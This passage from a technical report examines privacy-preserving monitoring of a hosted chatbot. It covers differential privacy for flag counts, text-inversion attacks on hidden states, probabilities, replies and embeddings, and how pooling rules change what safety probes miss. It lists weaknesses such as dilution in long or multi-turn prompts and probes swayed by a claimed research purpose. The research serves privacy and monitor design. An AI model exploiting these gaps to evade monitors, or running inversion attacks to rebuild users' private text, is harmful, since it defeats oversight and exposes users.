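| On each device, full budget each week | One user's data for a week, even against the provider | 960 | No |

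Even the exact counts vary by chance. If flags arise independently, the difference between two such weeks has a standard deviation of about 10, so a rise of 20 is suggestive but not conclusive. Adding weekly noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 increases the standard deviation of the difference only slightly, to 10.2. With the split budget, it increases to about 104, five times the rise the auditor is looking for. Even if the count stayed at 60 for half a year, the difference between the two half-year averages would be only about as large as its standard deviation. With noise on each device, the weekly count would have to rise by roughly 2,700 to stand out by two standard deviations.

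The provider can do better by limiting what each user contributes, which Near and Darais discuss as a way to protect whole users. If each user counts only in the first week of the year in which the probe flags them, adding or removing a user changes just one of the 52 counts, by one. The yearly guarantee is then ε = 1 with noise of only 1.4 per week. An auditor would notice 20 new offenders but not 20 returning ones. Someone the probe flagged by mistake in January would also not be counted again until the following year. The provider has to keep a list of everyone it has already counted, and that list might be more useful to a thief than the counts.

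Despite its strong guarantee, local noise achieves little for a hosted chatbot, because it hides a one-bit flag from a provider that already has the technician's full text. It would matter for a model that runs on the user's own computer and reports only flags. The central model is the realistic choice for a hosted service, but it works only if the holder of the exact data is trustworthy. Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data would cancel the guarantee completely.

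### Running totals and alarms

Monitoring goes on all year, and two methods use less of the privacy budget than making a fresh count each time. One of them, continual counting, keeps a running total. Suppose the provider updates its total of flagged users every hour and counts each user once a year. If it adds noise with ε = 1 to each hour's count and sums the results, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 132 after a year (8,760 hours).

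The alternative is to add noise to blocks of hours. The provider counts the flags in single hours, pairs of hours, blocks of four, and so on up to 8,192, and adds noise to each count. The total after 13 hours is the sum of three blocks (hours 1 to 8, hours 9 to 12 and hour 13), so it contains three noise terms instead of 13. Each flag falls into one block of each of the 14 sizes, so each block gets 1/14 of the privacy budget and more noise than if the provider released only hourly counts. But no total during the year needs more than 13 blocks, and the standard deviation of its noise never exceeds about 71. This helps with a slow build-up over many months. It doesn't help with weekly reports, because adding up 52 noisy weekly counts gives a smaller error.

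The provider keeps the running total and the blocks in memory, where a thief could steal them or a court could order their disclosure. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a stricter property, pan-privacy, under which an algorithm stays differentially private even if an adversary sees its internal state. A pan-private counter would have to add noise as flags arrive instead of waiting until publication.

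An auditor who only wants an alarm can use the sparse vector technique. The provider adds noise to a threshold once, adds fresh noise to each week's count, and reports only whether the noisy count is above the noisy threshold, stopping after the first "above". Additional weeks below the threshold don't increase the privacy loss. One user can change each count by at most one, and moving the threshold by one would compensate for this in all of those weeks, so the noise on the threshold protects them all and only the final "above" needs further protection.

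In the usual version with ε = 1, the combined noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of about 6.3, even if the probe flags the same user every week. Splitting the budget over 52 published counts gave a standard deviation of 74. Suppose the count is normally 40 and the provider sets the threshold at 70. The noise would then cause a false alarm in less than 2% of years. A week with 100 flagged users would almost certainly set off the alarm, but a week with 60 would do so only about 5% of the time. The alarm does not reveal who is responsible or by how much the count exceeded the threshold, and setting it off uses up the year's budget.

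The technique is also easy to get wrong. Annamalai and colleagues report that manual analysis has shown that most published implementations are not differentially private at all. One tempting shortcut is to publish the noisy count that set off the alarm, but this reuses noise that must stay secret for the privacy proof to hold.

### Guarantees for the innocent only

Ordinary differential privacy gives an extortionist the same protection as a careful contractor. Kearns, Roth and colleagues propose dropping the protection for people who are legitimate targets (*Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, 2015). They imagine an agency searching a social network for terrorists or for people with an infectious disease. Everyone is either targeted or protected, and the agency can find out which by investigating them, for example through surveillance or a medical test. It has the resources for only a limited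 number of investigations.

Their definition keeps the inequality but changes which datasets count as neighbours. Two networks are neighbours if they have the same targets and differ only in the links of one protected person. The agency may therefore reveal links between targets freely, but its output must reveal little about who a protected person knows. The definition does not protect information about whether someone is a target, since the purpose of the search is to find that out.

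The search starts from a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any targets it finds, until every remaining contact is protected. This stage needs no noise, because the group of connected targets is the same whatever links the protected people have. To find another group, the algorithm scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts, adds Laplace noise to the scores and investigates people in order of their noisy scores. Finding *k* groups uses (*k* − 1)ε of the privacy budget, however many people the agency investigates.

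Kearns and colleagues tested this with simulated targets in a network of 235,710 film actors, who were linked if they had appeared in the same film. The noise corresponded to ε = 0.05 for each new group. If most of the targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise, and the factor e^ε levelled off at about 1.17. The gap between the two searches was wider when there were several medium-sized groups. If all the groups were small, both searches found few targets. The factor e^ε stayed below 2 throughout.

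A chatbot provider could search the same way, starting from a known extortionist and following links between accounts that share a payment card or an unusual prompt. The guarantee would limit what the resulting bans or arrests reveal about innocent customers' links, but not what the investigators see. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency that investigated the entire population and published only the targets would satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0. They reject this option because of its cost and because society may not accept a background check on everyone. The cost is much lower for a provider that already runs a probe on every conversation.

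One-sided differential privacy applies a similar idea to records of any kind. A policy labels each record as sensitive or not, and the inequality protects only the sensitive ones. Suppose the policy treats every innocent conversation as sensitive and every conversation about extortion as not sensitive. The provider can then show the auditor none of the innocent conversations and each extortion conversation in full with probability 1 − e^−ε, which is 63% at ε = 1. That gives a true positive rate of 63% with no false positives, which the ordinary definition would forbid. The one-sided definition allows it because the inequality runs only from sensitive records to others. An innocent conversation always stays hidden, so an extortion conversation must stay hidden with probability at least e^−ε, which is 37% at ε = 1 and 0.7% at ε = 5.

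An obvious objection is that someone must first decide who the targets are. Kearns and colleagues assume that everyone has a fixed status and that an investigation always identifies it correctly. If a probe with a false positive rate of 0.1% assigned the labels for a million users, about 1,000 innocent people would lose all protection. The proof would still hold for everybody else, as it would if a government added journalists to the list of targets.

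The objection is more serious for chatbots than for the cases Kearns and colleagues had in mind. A medical test can establish that someone is infected without revealing who they know, but the evidence about the technician is his private conversation itself. A person or program has to read it, including the remark about chemotherapy, to decide whether he deserves privacy for it. His status may also change as he writes, since mentioning the clinic's written consent could change his classification from target to contractor.

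A provider can reduce the danger by publishing a narrow definition of a target, requiring a second person to confirm each label and limiting the number of conversations that staff may open. ε does not measure how well these rules work, because they govern what people do. Guarantees that protect only innocent people are most useful when independent evidence has already identified a target, for example when police have seized an extortionist's computer and the provider needs to find his partners.

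### Setting a guarantee for monitoring

For each published record, the provider would have to decide at least five things: the unit, ε, the period, who holds the raw data and how outsiders can check compliance. For the weekly count, a complete promise might be that all the counts published in one calendar year together satisfy ε = 1 for each user, with all the accounts that the provider can link to a user treated as one.

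NIST's guidelines help most with the unit of privacy. According to OpenDP's *standards and guidance*, neither they nor the international standard ISO/IEC 20889 explains how to choose a privacy budget. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, they add, and experiments have found weak protection at the upper end of that range. A NIST article, by contrast, describes values below 5 as conservative and values from 5 to 20 as robust in a variety of cases, and notes that nobody had successfully attacked the deployed systems it lists. According to a calculation on the blog *Ted is writing things*, an attacker's suspicion of 10% could rise to more than 99% at ε = 7. The article and the calculation can both be right, because the calculation gives the worst case and the article relies on attacks that people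 have tried.

A published ε means little without the unit and the period. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of about 19.6 for the 2020 redistricting data, which it releases once a decade. Google used 2.64 per user per day for its reports on movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google's number is smaller, but simple addition over a year gives about 960. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog Ted is writing things, includes deployments in its main list only if both ε and the unit are published. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε values span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about them.

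Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that this difficulty is no reason to prefer other methods, and that treating it as one leads decision-makers to unsafe choices. That seems right for weekly counts, where the alternative is usually to release exact counts and hope that nobody can work out an individual's data by subtracting one from another. The argument is weaker for a search for one offender, because differential privacy limits detection there however well the provider chooses ε.

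The holder of the raw data also determines which questions auditors can ask. Near and Darais distinguish releasing a fixed set of statistics from answering new questions as they arise. A provider with a zero data retention arrangement could compute fixed weekly counts while it processes requests and then delete the text, but it could not answer a new question that an auditor thought of a year later. If the provider keeps the data to answer new questions, it has to guard the data for longer and refuse further questions once the privacy budget is used up. The guarantee also covers only the noisy record, so publishing private counts does not protect any transcripts the provider keeps.

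Outsiders can use the limit on detection to test whether a provider adds enough noise. Annamalai and colleagues describe audits in which testers plant known records, run the procedure, and try to tell from the output whether a record was included. Suppose a provider claims ε = 1 for its weekly count. The testers run the software 10,000 times with a planted account that the probe always flags, and 10,000 times without it. If they judge the account present in 10% of the runs with it and 1% of the runs without it, the ratio is 10, which requires an ε of at least 2.3, so the provider's claim is false.

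If the testers fail to break the claim, they have evidence for it but not proof, since a better test might succeed. Early methods needed millions of runs, while some newer ones need only one, but Annamalai and colleagues find that for complex procedures these still produce estimates too far from the theoretical limit to expose many faults. A weekly count is simple enough to test well. Even so, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in how computers round numbers that lets an attacker defeat textbook Laplace noise with a few queries, and Near and Darais advise using well-tested libraries instead of writing new code. None of these tests would catch an employee who opened the technician's stored transcript, so auditors would also need the logs of who had read what.

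## Experiments that rebuild text from per-token signals

A provider can add noise to a weekly count and still use it, but enough noise to stop someone from recovering text from a hidden state also makes the state unusable. If the provider keeps per-token signals without noise, the user's privacy depends on how well someone who reads the signals can turn them back into text. Researchers have tried this with several of the records that the technician's conversation could leave behind.

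### Hidden states

SIPIT inverts hidden states by trying real tokens until one reproduces the stored state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tests a method that adjusts a vector before trying real tokens. The attacker has the weights of GPT-2 Small and the last-layer state for every position. At each position, the attacker puts an arbitrary vector in place of the missing token's embedding, runs the model, and measures how far the computed state is from the stored one. The attacker then uses gradients to adjust the vector and reduce that distance. After up to 2,000 adjustments, the attacker runs the model on the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector, one at a time, and keeps the first token that reproduces the stored state.

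The test prompts were the first ten tokens of web pages. With 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. SIPIT is still the better attack. When both were tested on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every one and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method took 18 to 31 seconds per token.

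The slower method's errors fall mostly on common function words. It recovers content words, which are usually the sensitive ones, almost perfectly. A wrong token makes all the later computed states drift away from the stored ones, and by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. An attacker can therefore tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original, and can locate the first error.

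### Probabilities

Next-token probabilities keep traces of much earlier text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts and measured how later predictions changed. Far from the change, likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed in their digits.

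Morris and colleagues tried to recover a prompt from a single list, the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B assigns to the token after the prompt. Their attacker can query the model but doesn't have its weights. They trained a second language model, with 222 million parameters, on 2.33 million instructions paired with such lists. This model splits each list into 42 pieces, processes the pieces as if they were words, and generates a prompt. It exactly recovered 27% of new instructions of up to 64 tokens, and 23% when the target was the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

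Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, gave the attacker the next-token probabilities at many steps of the model's reply, reasoning that the reply may not reflect some part of the prompt until later. Complete lists of probabilities for many steps take up a lot of space, so they looked for a way to compress them without losing information.

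To produce the probabilities, a model multiplies its final hidden state **h** by a fixed matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary entry, and then rescales these numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for one reference token cancels the rescaling:

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*₀ = (**w**ᵢ − **w**₀) · **h**

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, **w**ᵢ is that token's row in the matrix, and 0 marks the reference token. Each token gives one linear equation for the same hidden state. If the state has *d* numbers, *d* + 1 probabilities are normally enough to determine it. An attacker without the matrix can't solve the equations, but can still train a model on the left-hand sides, which carry the same information.

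The table shows how many prompts each attack recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

| What the attacker reads | Instructions like those in training | Code prompts | Requests to a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at one step (best earlier version) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Several replies, as text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

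The often-quoted rise from 17% to 60% is for code prompts, and the attack that scored 17% used no probabilities. The last column, which uses prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, is probably closest to what a monitoring system processes. Exact recovery is much rarer there, but the attack scored 66% on token F1, a measure that counts both wrong and missing tokens. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more robust safety and instruction training. With 32 steps, the attack recovered 33% of the instructions and 5% of the assistant requests.

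An attacker who has the weights can search for the prompt directly. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), Skapars, Manino and colleagues recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens from a model's raw output scores, with no false positives. They tested models from 33 million to 3 billion parameters and found that text length and vocabulary size affect the difficulty more than model size does.

The risk is more serious if a provider saves the full list of probabilities at every token. A reader with the model's weights could use the equation above to solve for the final hidden state at each position, apart from rounding errors, and then run SIPIT. Trimming the lists would help only if the provider cut them heavily. For Llama-3.3-70B, about 8,200 of the 128,000 probabilities would be enough to solve for the hidden state.

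If the provider keeps only the five highest probabilities at each step, it discards those of the unlikely tokens, where Morris and colleagues found most of the lasting traces of the text. An auditor could still tell from those five whether the model narrowly refused the technician.

Saving only the probability of each token that came next may still expose the text. A reader with the model could work from left to right, computing the probability of every possible next token given the text recovered so far and keeping the tokens that match the stored number. Hardly any other token will match a number like 0.3127. Many unlikely tokens could share a very small value, but the numbers at later positions would eliminate most of the wrong ones. None of these experiments tried this attack.

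### Output text alone

A provider might delete what users write and keep only the model's replies, since the replies show whether the model helped with something harmful. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the prompt an attacker can recover from a single reply. The attacker can query the model but can't see its weights or probabilities.

They trained a model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it. For training text, they started the target model from each token in its vocabulary, let it continue for up to 256 tokens, and reversed the order of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the backward model on 400 real prompts with the target's replies. Given a new reply, the backward model reads it from end to beginning, then keeps going backwards to predict the prompt.

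Suhail and colleagues report 64.8% exact matches on 100 test prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens, with Qwen3-0.6B Chat as the target. The best earlier method reached 25.4% in the same test. They also report an average token F1 of 63.6%, but every exact match has an F1 of 100%, so the average can't be lower than the share of exact matches. At least one of the two figures must use an unusual definition, so the 64.8% can't safely be compared with exact-match rates from other experiments.

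The rate fell to 17% for replies from Llama-2 7B Chat, a model from a different family. Similarity of meaning, measured by comparing text embeddings, fell only from 86 to 84 out of 100. This is weak evidence that the rebuilt text kept the meaning, because in the tests by Morris and colleagues, guesses that never matched a prompt exactly and got few of its words right still scored about 78.

A reader can sometimes learn private information without an attack. If the assistant wished the technician well for Tuesday's chemotherapy, the reader can tell from that reply alone that he is ill.

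### Pooled vectors

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, usually for search. Embedding models commonly pool the vectors of individual tokens, according to *ctELM* (2026), a study of clinical trial embeddings. Attacks on embeddings are therefore the closest available test of whether averaging over tokens protects the text.

Three of the *Language Model Inversion* researchers had already introduced vec2text, an attack that rebuilds text from its embedding, in 2023. The attacker needs the stored embedding and a way to embed other texts. One trained model writes a first guess at the text. Over several rounds, the attacker embeds the current guess, and a second trained model compares that embedding with the stored one and revises the guess. In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. According to *ctELM*, a 2025 reproduction confirmed the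 main findings.

Pooling 32 tokens into one vector can leave almost all the wording recoverable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) repeated the attack on two commercial embedding models and one older open model. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind, and allowed up to five rounds of revision. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

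| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Elaasar and Lopes caution against comparing these rates with the 92%, because the test texts and settings differ. They also suggest that stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health-related texts easy to recover. They did not test clinical notes. A remark in the technician's own words might be harder to recover.

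Later attacks need less preparation. *SHARD* (2026) mentions ZSInvert, which doesn't have to train a new inversion model for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training. In Zero2Text, a general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. *Embedding Inference Attack* finds that all the attacks it compares need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. That requirement would stop some thieves, but a provider's own staff could easily have both.

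These results don't transfer directly to an average of a chat model's hidden states, because developers train embedding models, but not chat models, to capture a text's meaning in one vector. The technician's conversation is also about 60 times longer than the 32-token texts.

Experiments on single hidden states give some idea of how passage length affects reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues recovered less of the wording from longer passages, but on Llama-3.2-3B the word overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, and the score for getting the topic right stayed at 0.68 or above. They also trained their attack on Wikipedia and tested it on short clinical summaries that a language model had written from public data. For Mistral-7B the topic score was 0.64, but the output included invented details, such as an implausible body mass index. A careless reader of such a reconstruction could conclude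 that the technician has an illness he doesn't have.

Pooling might protect more when the provider combines it with noise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tests an encoder that merges every four tokens into one vector and adds noise. An attack that needs no training recovered no meaningful wording from either the sequence of merged vectors or their average. The test doesn't separate the effect of pooling from that of noise, and an attacker who trained a model on noisy examples might do better.

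Adding noise to embeddings also reduces their accuracy. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tests a defence that adds more noise to privacy-sensitive dimensions. On GTR-base embeddings, the defence reduced measured leakage from 60% to 19%, but it lowered the score on a sentence-comparison task from 74 to 65.

### Sparse features

A provider that stores sparse features keeps a few dozen active units per token and drops the rest. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested whether sparsity protects the input, using images instead of text. In collaborative inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate values to a server, which runs the rest. The researchers kept the largest 5% of these values and set the others to zero.

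The remaining data consists of the positions of the active units and their values. Hoefler and colleagues gave each part separately to an attacker, who trained a decoder on similar images and tried to rebuild the originals. The table shows the results on small photographs, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images.

| What the attacker receives | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
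| All values, no sparsity | 0.559 |
| Positions and values of the top 5% | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.428 |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

Nearly all of the leakage came from the positions of the active units, meaning which units were active. Their values added almost nothing and were useless without the positions. On photographs of faces, the positions alone let the attacker identify people far more often than chance. An attacker who had no images and had to search for an input that matched the positions scored only 0.059. A decoder trained on as few as 100 images did better, so a provider that tested its records only with this kind of search would badly underestimate the risk.

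No comparable test on the sparse features of a language model appears to exist. The images came from a network whose units were not trained to be sparse or readable, so a provider can't use the figures to estimate how much text would leak. But there is reason to expect substantial leakage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the autoencoder's decoder as a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so anyone with the decoder can turn features and their values back into an approximate hidden state. It is an open question whether the approximation is close enough for SIPIT.

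Keeping only a list of active features, without their values, would probably not make the record safe. In the image experiments, the information leaked through the list, and the feature names can reveal the technician's illness even without an attack.

### How many bits a record holds

Experiments show what current attacks can recover, but better attacks may follow. A record's size in bits sets a limit that holds for any attack because, as Hoefler and colleagues point out, a record computed from an input can't carry more bits of information about that input than it contains.

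Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so an arbitrary sequence of 2,000 tokens takes about 33,200 bits. Ordinary text takes fewer bits because it is far more predictable. If a language model predicts the technician's conversation with a perplexity of 10, its average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The conversation then takes about 3.3 bits per token, or 6,600 bits in total.

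The table compares this with several records of the same conversation. It assumes a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, 16 bits per number, and 50 active features out of 65,536.

| Record | Maximum information in bits |
|---|---|
| Hidden state for every token | 131 million |
| Positions of active features for every token | 1.2 million |
| One hidden state, or the average of all of them | 65,536 |
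| Probability of each actual token, at 16 bits | 32,000 |
| Probe score for every token, at 8 bits | 16,000 |
| Probe score for every ten tokens, at 8 bits | 1,600 |
| One probe score for the conversation, at 8 bits | 8 |

A single hidden state has enough bits to encode the whole conversation, even if the text is gibberish. An average of hidden states does too, so limited capacity alone doesn't protect pooled hidden states. The 8-bit probe scores for every token have too few bits to distinguish all possible sequences, but more than twice as many as ordinary text needs. The number of bits therefore doesn't rule out rebuilding an ordinary conversation from its probe scores.

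Nobody appears to have published an attack on sequences of probe scores. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) covers attacks that start from probabilities, output text and hidden states. But researchers have recovered text from signals that were never meant to be recorded. In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) reconstructed replies and inferred facts such as a user's illness from memory activity on a shared graphics processor. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) recovered replies from traces in a computer's processor cache.

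An attack on probe scores could search left to right, like the attack on probabilities. The reader would need the model and the probe to compute a score for every plausible next token at each position, and would keep the tokens whose scores match the stored one. If there are ten plausible tokens and their scores spread evenly over the 256 levels of an 8-bit score, at least one of the nine wrong tokens would match by chance about 3.5% of the time. The reader could use later scores to rule out most of these false matches.

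Real scores are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In the technician's conversation, almost all of them are close to 0.05. If the scores effectively took only two values, each would narrow ten candidate tokens to about five, and nearly ten million texts would still fit the record after ten tokens. Scores from one probe that barely vary probably protect the wording well. Each probe the provider adds weakens that protection, because 20 different scores per token begin to resemble a small hidden state.

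Providers can easily reduce the capacity. Rounding each score to four levels would leave at most 4,000 bits, fewer than the 6,600 needed to identify the text, and an auditor would still see the bump near token 1,400. Keeping one score for every ten tokens would leave at most 1,600 bits and still cover the 40 harmful tokens with about four scores. Neither record could reliably identify the whole text, although 1,600 bits could in principle identify about 480 predictable tokens. A reader who already has the assistant's replies would also need fewer bits to recover the rest.

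A single score for a whole conversation rules out verbatim recovery, unless the reader already suspects one of a few specific texts and only needs the score to choose between them. With ten options for each of 2,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. A score with 256 possible values can improve a reader's chance of guessing the right one by a factor of at most 256, which leaves that chance at practically zero.

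A score like this can still reveal a sensitive fact. Suppose the provider also runs a probe for serious illness, so that the assistant can respond with more care, and stores one score per conversation. Suppose too that 2% of conversations mention a serious illness, and that the score is high in 90% of those and in 1% of the others. If the technician's conversation has a high score, the probability that it mentions a serious illness rises from 2% to about 65%. Storing only whether the score was high or low would not lower that probability.

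## Experiments on detecting intent after scores are pooled

Storing one score per conversation keeps the technician's wording private, but the score is useful to an auditor only if it distinguishes his conversation from harmless ones. That depends largely on how the provider combines the scores for the 2,000 tokens.

### Six pooling rules

Suppose a user's request to lock a clinic's files takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token conversation. Those 20 tokens each score 0.95, and the rest score 0.05. In a harmless conversation of the same length, one token ("kill" in "kill the process") scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.05. A useful pooling rule should score the first conversation much higher than the harmless one.

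The table applies the six rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared. Here sᵢ is the score of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. The examples use φ = 0.2 and *T* = 20.

| Rule | Formula | Harmful passage | Stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ sᵢ | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| Maximum | max sᵢ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last token | sₙ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/φ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/φ) | 0.48 | 0.09 |
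| Maximum of rolling means | maxᵢ (1/*T*) Σ sᵢ₊ₜ, for *t* = 0 to *T* − 1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Attention | Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σ e^(qⱼ) | Depends on training | Depends on training |

The mean score barely reflects the harmful passage because it averages in the rest of the text, and the maximum score can't distinguish the passage from the stray token. The last token's score doesn't reflect the passage because the technician has gone back to his backup schedule by then.

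Softmax weighting gives high scores more influence, and the temperature φ sets how much more. With φ = 0.1, the two conversations score 0.94 and 0.77, so the rule behaves almost like the maximum. With φ = 1, they score 0.07 and 0.05, which is close to the mean.

The rolling-mean rule averages the scores in each window of *T* neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. It works best when the window is no longer than the harmful passage. A 40-token window would give the 20-token passage a score of 0.5.

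An attention probe gives each token a value vᵢ, which measures how harmful the token looks, and a second number qᵢ, which determines how much that value counts. McKenzie and colleagues show an example in which "jammer" has a high value but "research" and "purposes" get most of the weight, so the probe rates the text as low-stakes. This weighting lets the probe take context into account, but it could also help someone who only claims to be doing research avoid being flagged.

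(McKenzie and colleagues pool raw scores and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 afterwards. In the example, this would lower the mean for the harmful passage from 0.059 to 0.053.)

### Short texts

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

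McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical dialogues, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled each text as high-stakes or low-stakes, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. No text was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Pooling by attention, softmax weighting or the mean worked best, with only small differences between them. Using the last token consistently worked badly. The maximum and the rolling mean did nearly as well as the top three on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because specific words made those dialogues high-stakes.

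The attention probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model reading the text caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues also saw signs of dilution in prompts they wrote by hand. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

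The last token did much better in *WHAT DO COMPLIANCE DETECTORS READ?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that checks whether a described case breaks a regulation. A simple probe on the final token's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. When the researchers rearranged the text to end with the rule instead of the case, the AUROC fell to 0.668. A provider can set the order of the text in a form but can't control how a user ends a conversation.

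The 0.952 is also weak evidence that the probe captured the meaning of the cases, because a detector based on word frequencies reached 0.896 and a probe trained only to tell positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. Much of the task could apparently be done by detecting whether a case sounded bad.

Averaging can work well on short replies. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *RELATIVE REPRESENTATIONS ENABLE PORTABLE WHITE-BOX MONITORING ACROSS LANGUAGE MODELS*, averaged hidden states over all tokens in a reply and trained linear probes to detect unsafe replies. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one dataset and 0.886 on another, measured against labels from a separate safety model.

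With a linear probe, the average of the raw token scores equals the score of the average hidden state. A provider that stores only the average state can therefore apply any linear probe that auditors train later, as long as the auditors need only the mean score. The privacy risk is that the average state may identify the conversation.

Bakker and Louizos also replaced the hidden states with their angles to the states of 600 reference prompts, and averaged those angles over the reply. Probes on these averages did almost as well, at 0.949 and 0.875. A probe trained on one model also worked on others without retraining, though less well, at about 0.86 and 0.84, so an auditor could keep using a detector after the provider changes models. At 16 bits each, 600 angles hold at most 9,600 bits, which is far fewer than a hidden state holds but more than the 6,600 needed to store the technician's text.

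### Very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on much longer inputs, because customers now give models entire codebases. They trained most of their probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks among code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, and harmless conversations about similar security topics.

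| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Same linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
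| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first two rows use the same kind of probe, trained the same way, so they show the effect of pooling most clearly. Replacing the mean with the highest moving average cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. This moving average gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average. In the example above, one stray token would lift it from 0.05 to 0.5.

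Length affects mean and maximum pooling differently. A 200-token request with scores of 0.95 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens raises the mean by only 0.0002. The maximum stays at 0.95 or higher, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the maximum raises a false alarm on 0.2% of 2,000-token conversations and on 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

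Attention weights have to add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can together outweigh the request. For a 200-token request to hold half the total weight, each of its tokens needs about 4,500 times the weight of an average other token. In a 2,000-token conversation, nine times would be enough. A probe trained on short prompts never had to learn such a large difference. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive.

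Kramár and colleagues selected the version that applies attention within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Tokens outside a window can't dilute a request within it, and a single stray token has less influence than when only the highest single-token score counts. This version still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, where the evidence may be spread over several messages.

The best pooling rule depends on whether the evidence is concentrated or spread out, and on how much harmless text surrounds it. A different threshold could also change the ranking of the rules. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using short prompts and penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The false alarm rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 such conversations.

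Pooling doesn't remove the need to read text. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors together than either did alone when Gemini read the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the uncertainty in this result was large. At a million conversations a day, the second model would read 80,000. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false positive rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first filter, which would expose the text of up to 40% of innocent conversations to a closer check.

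### Scores for blocks of tokens

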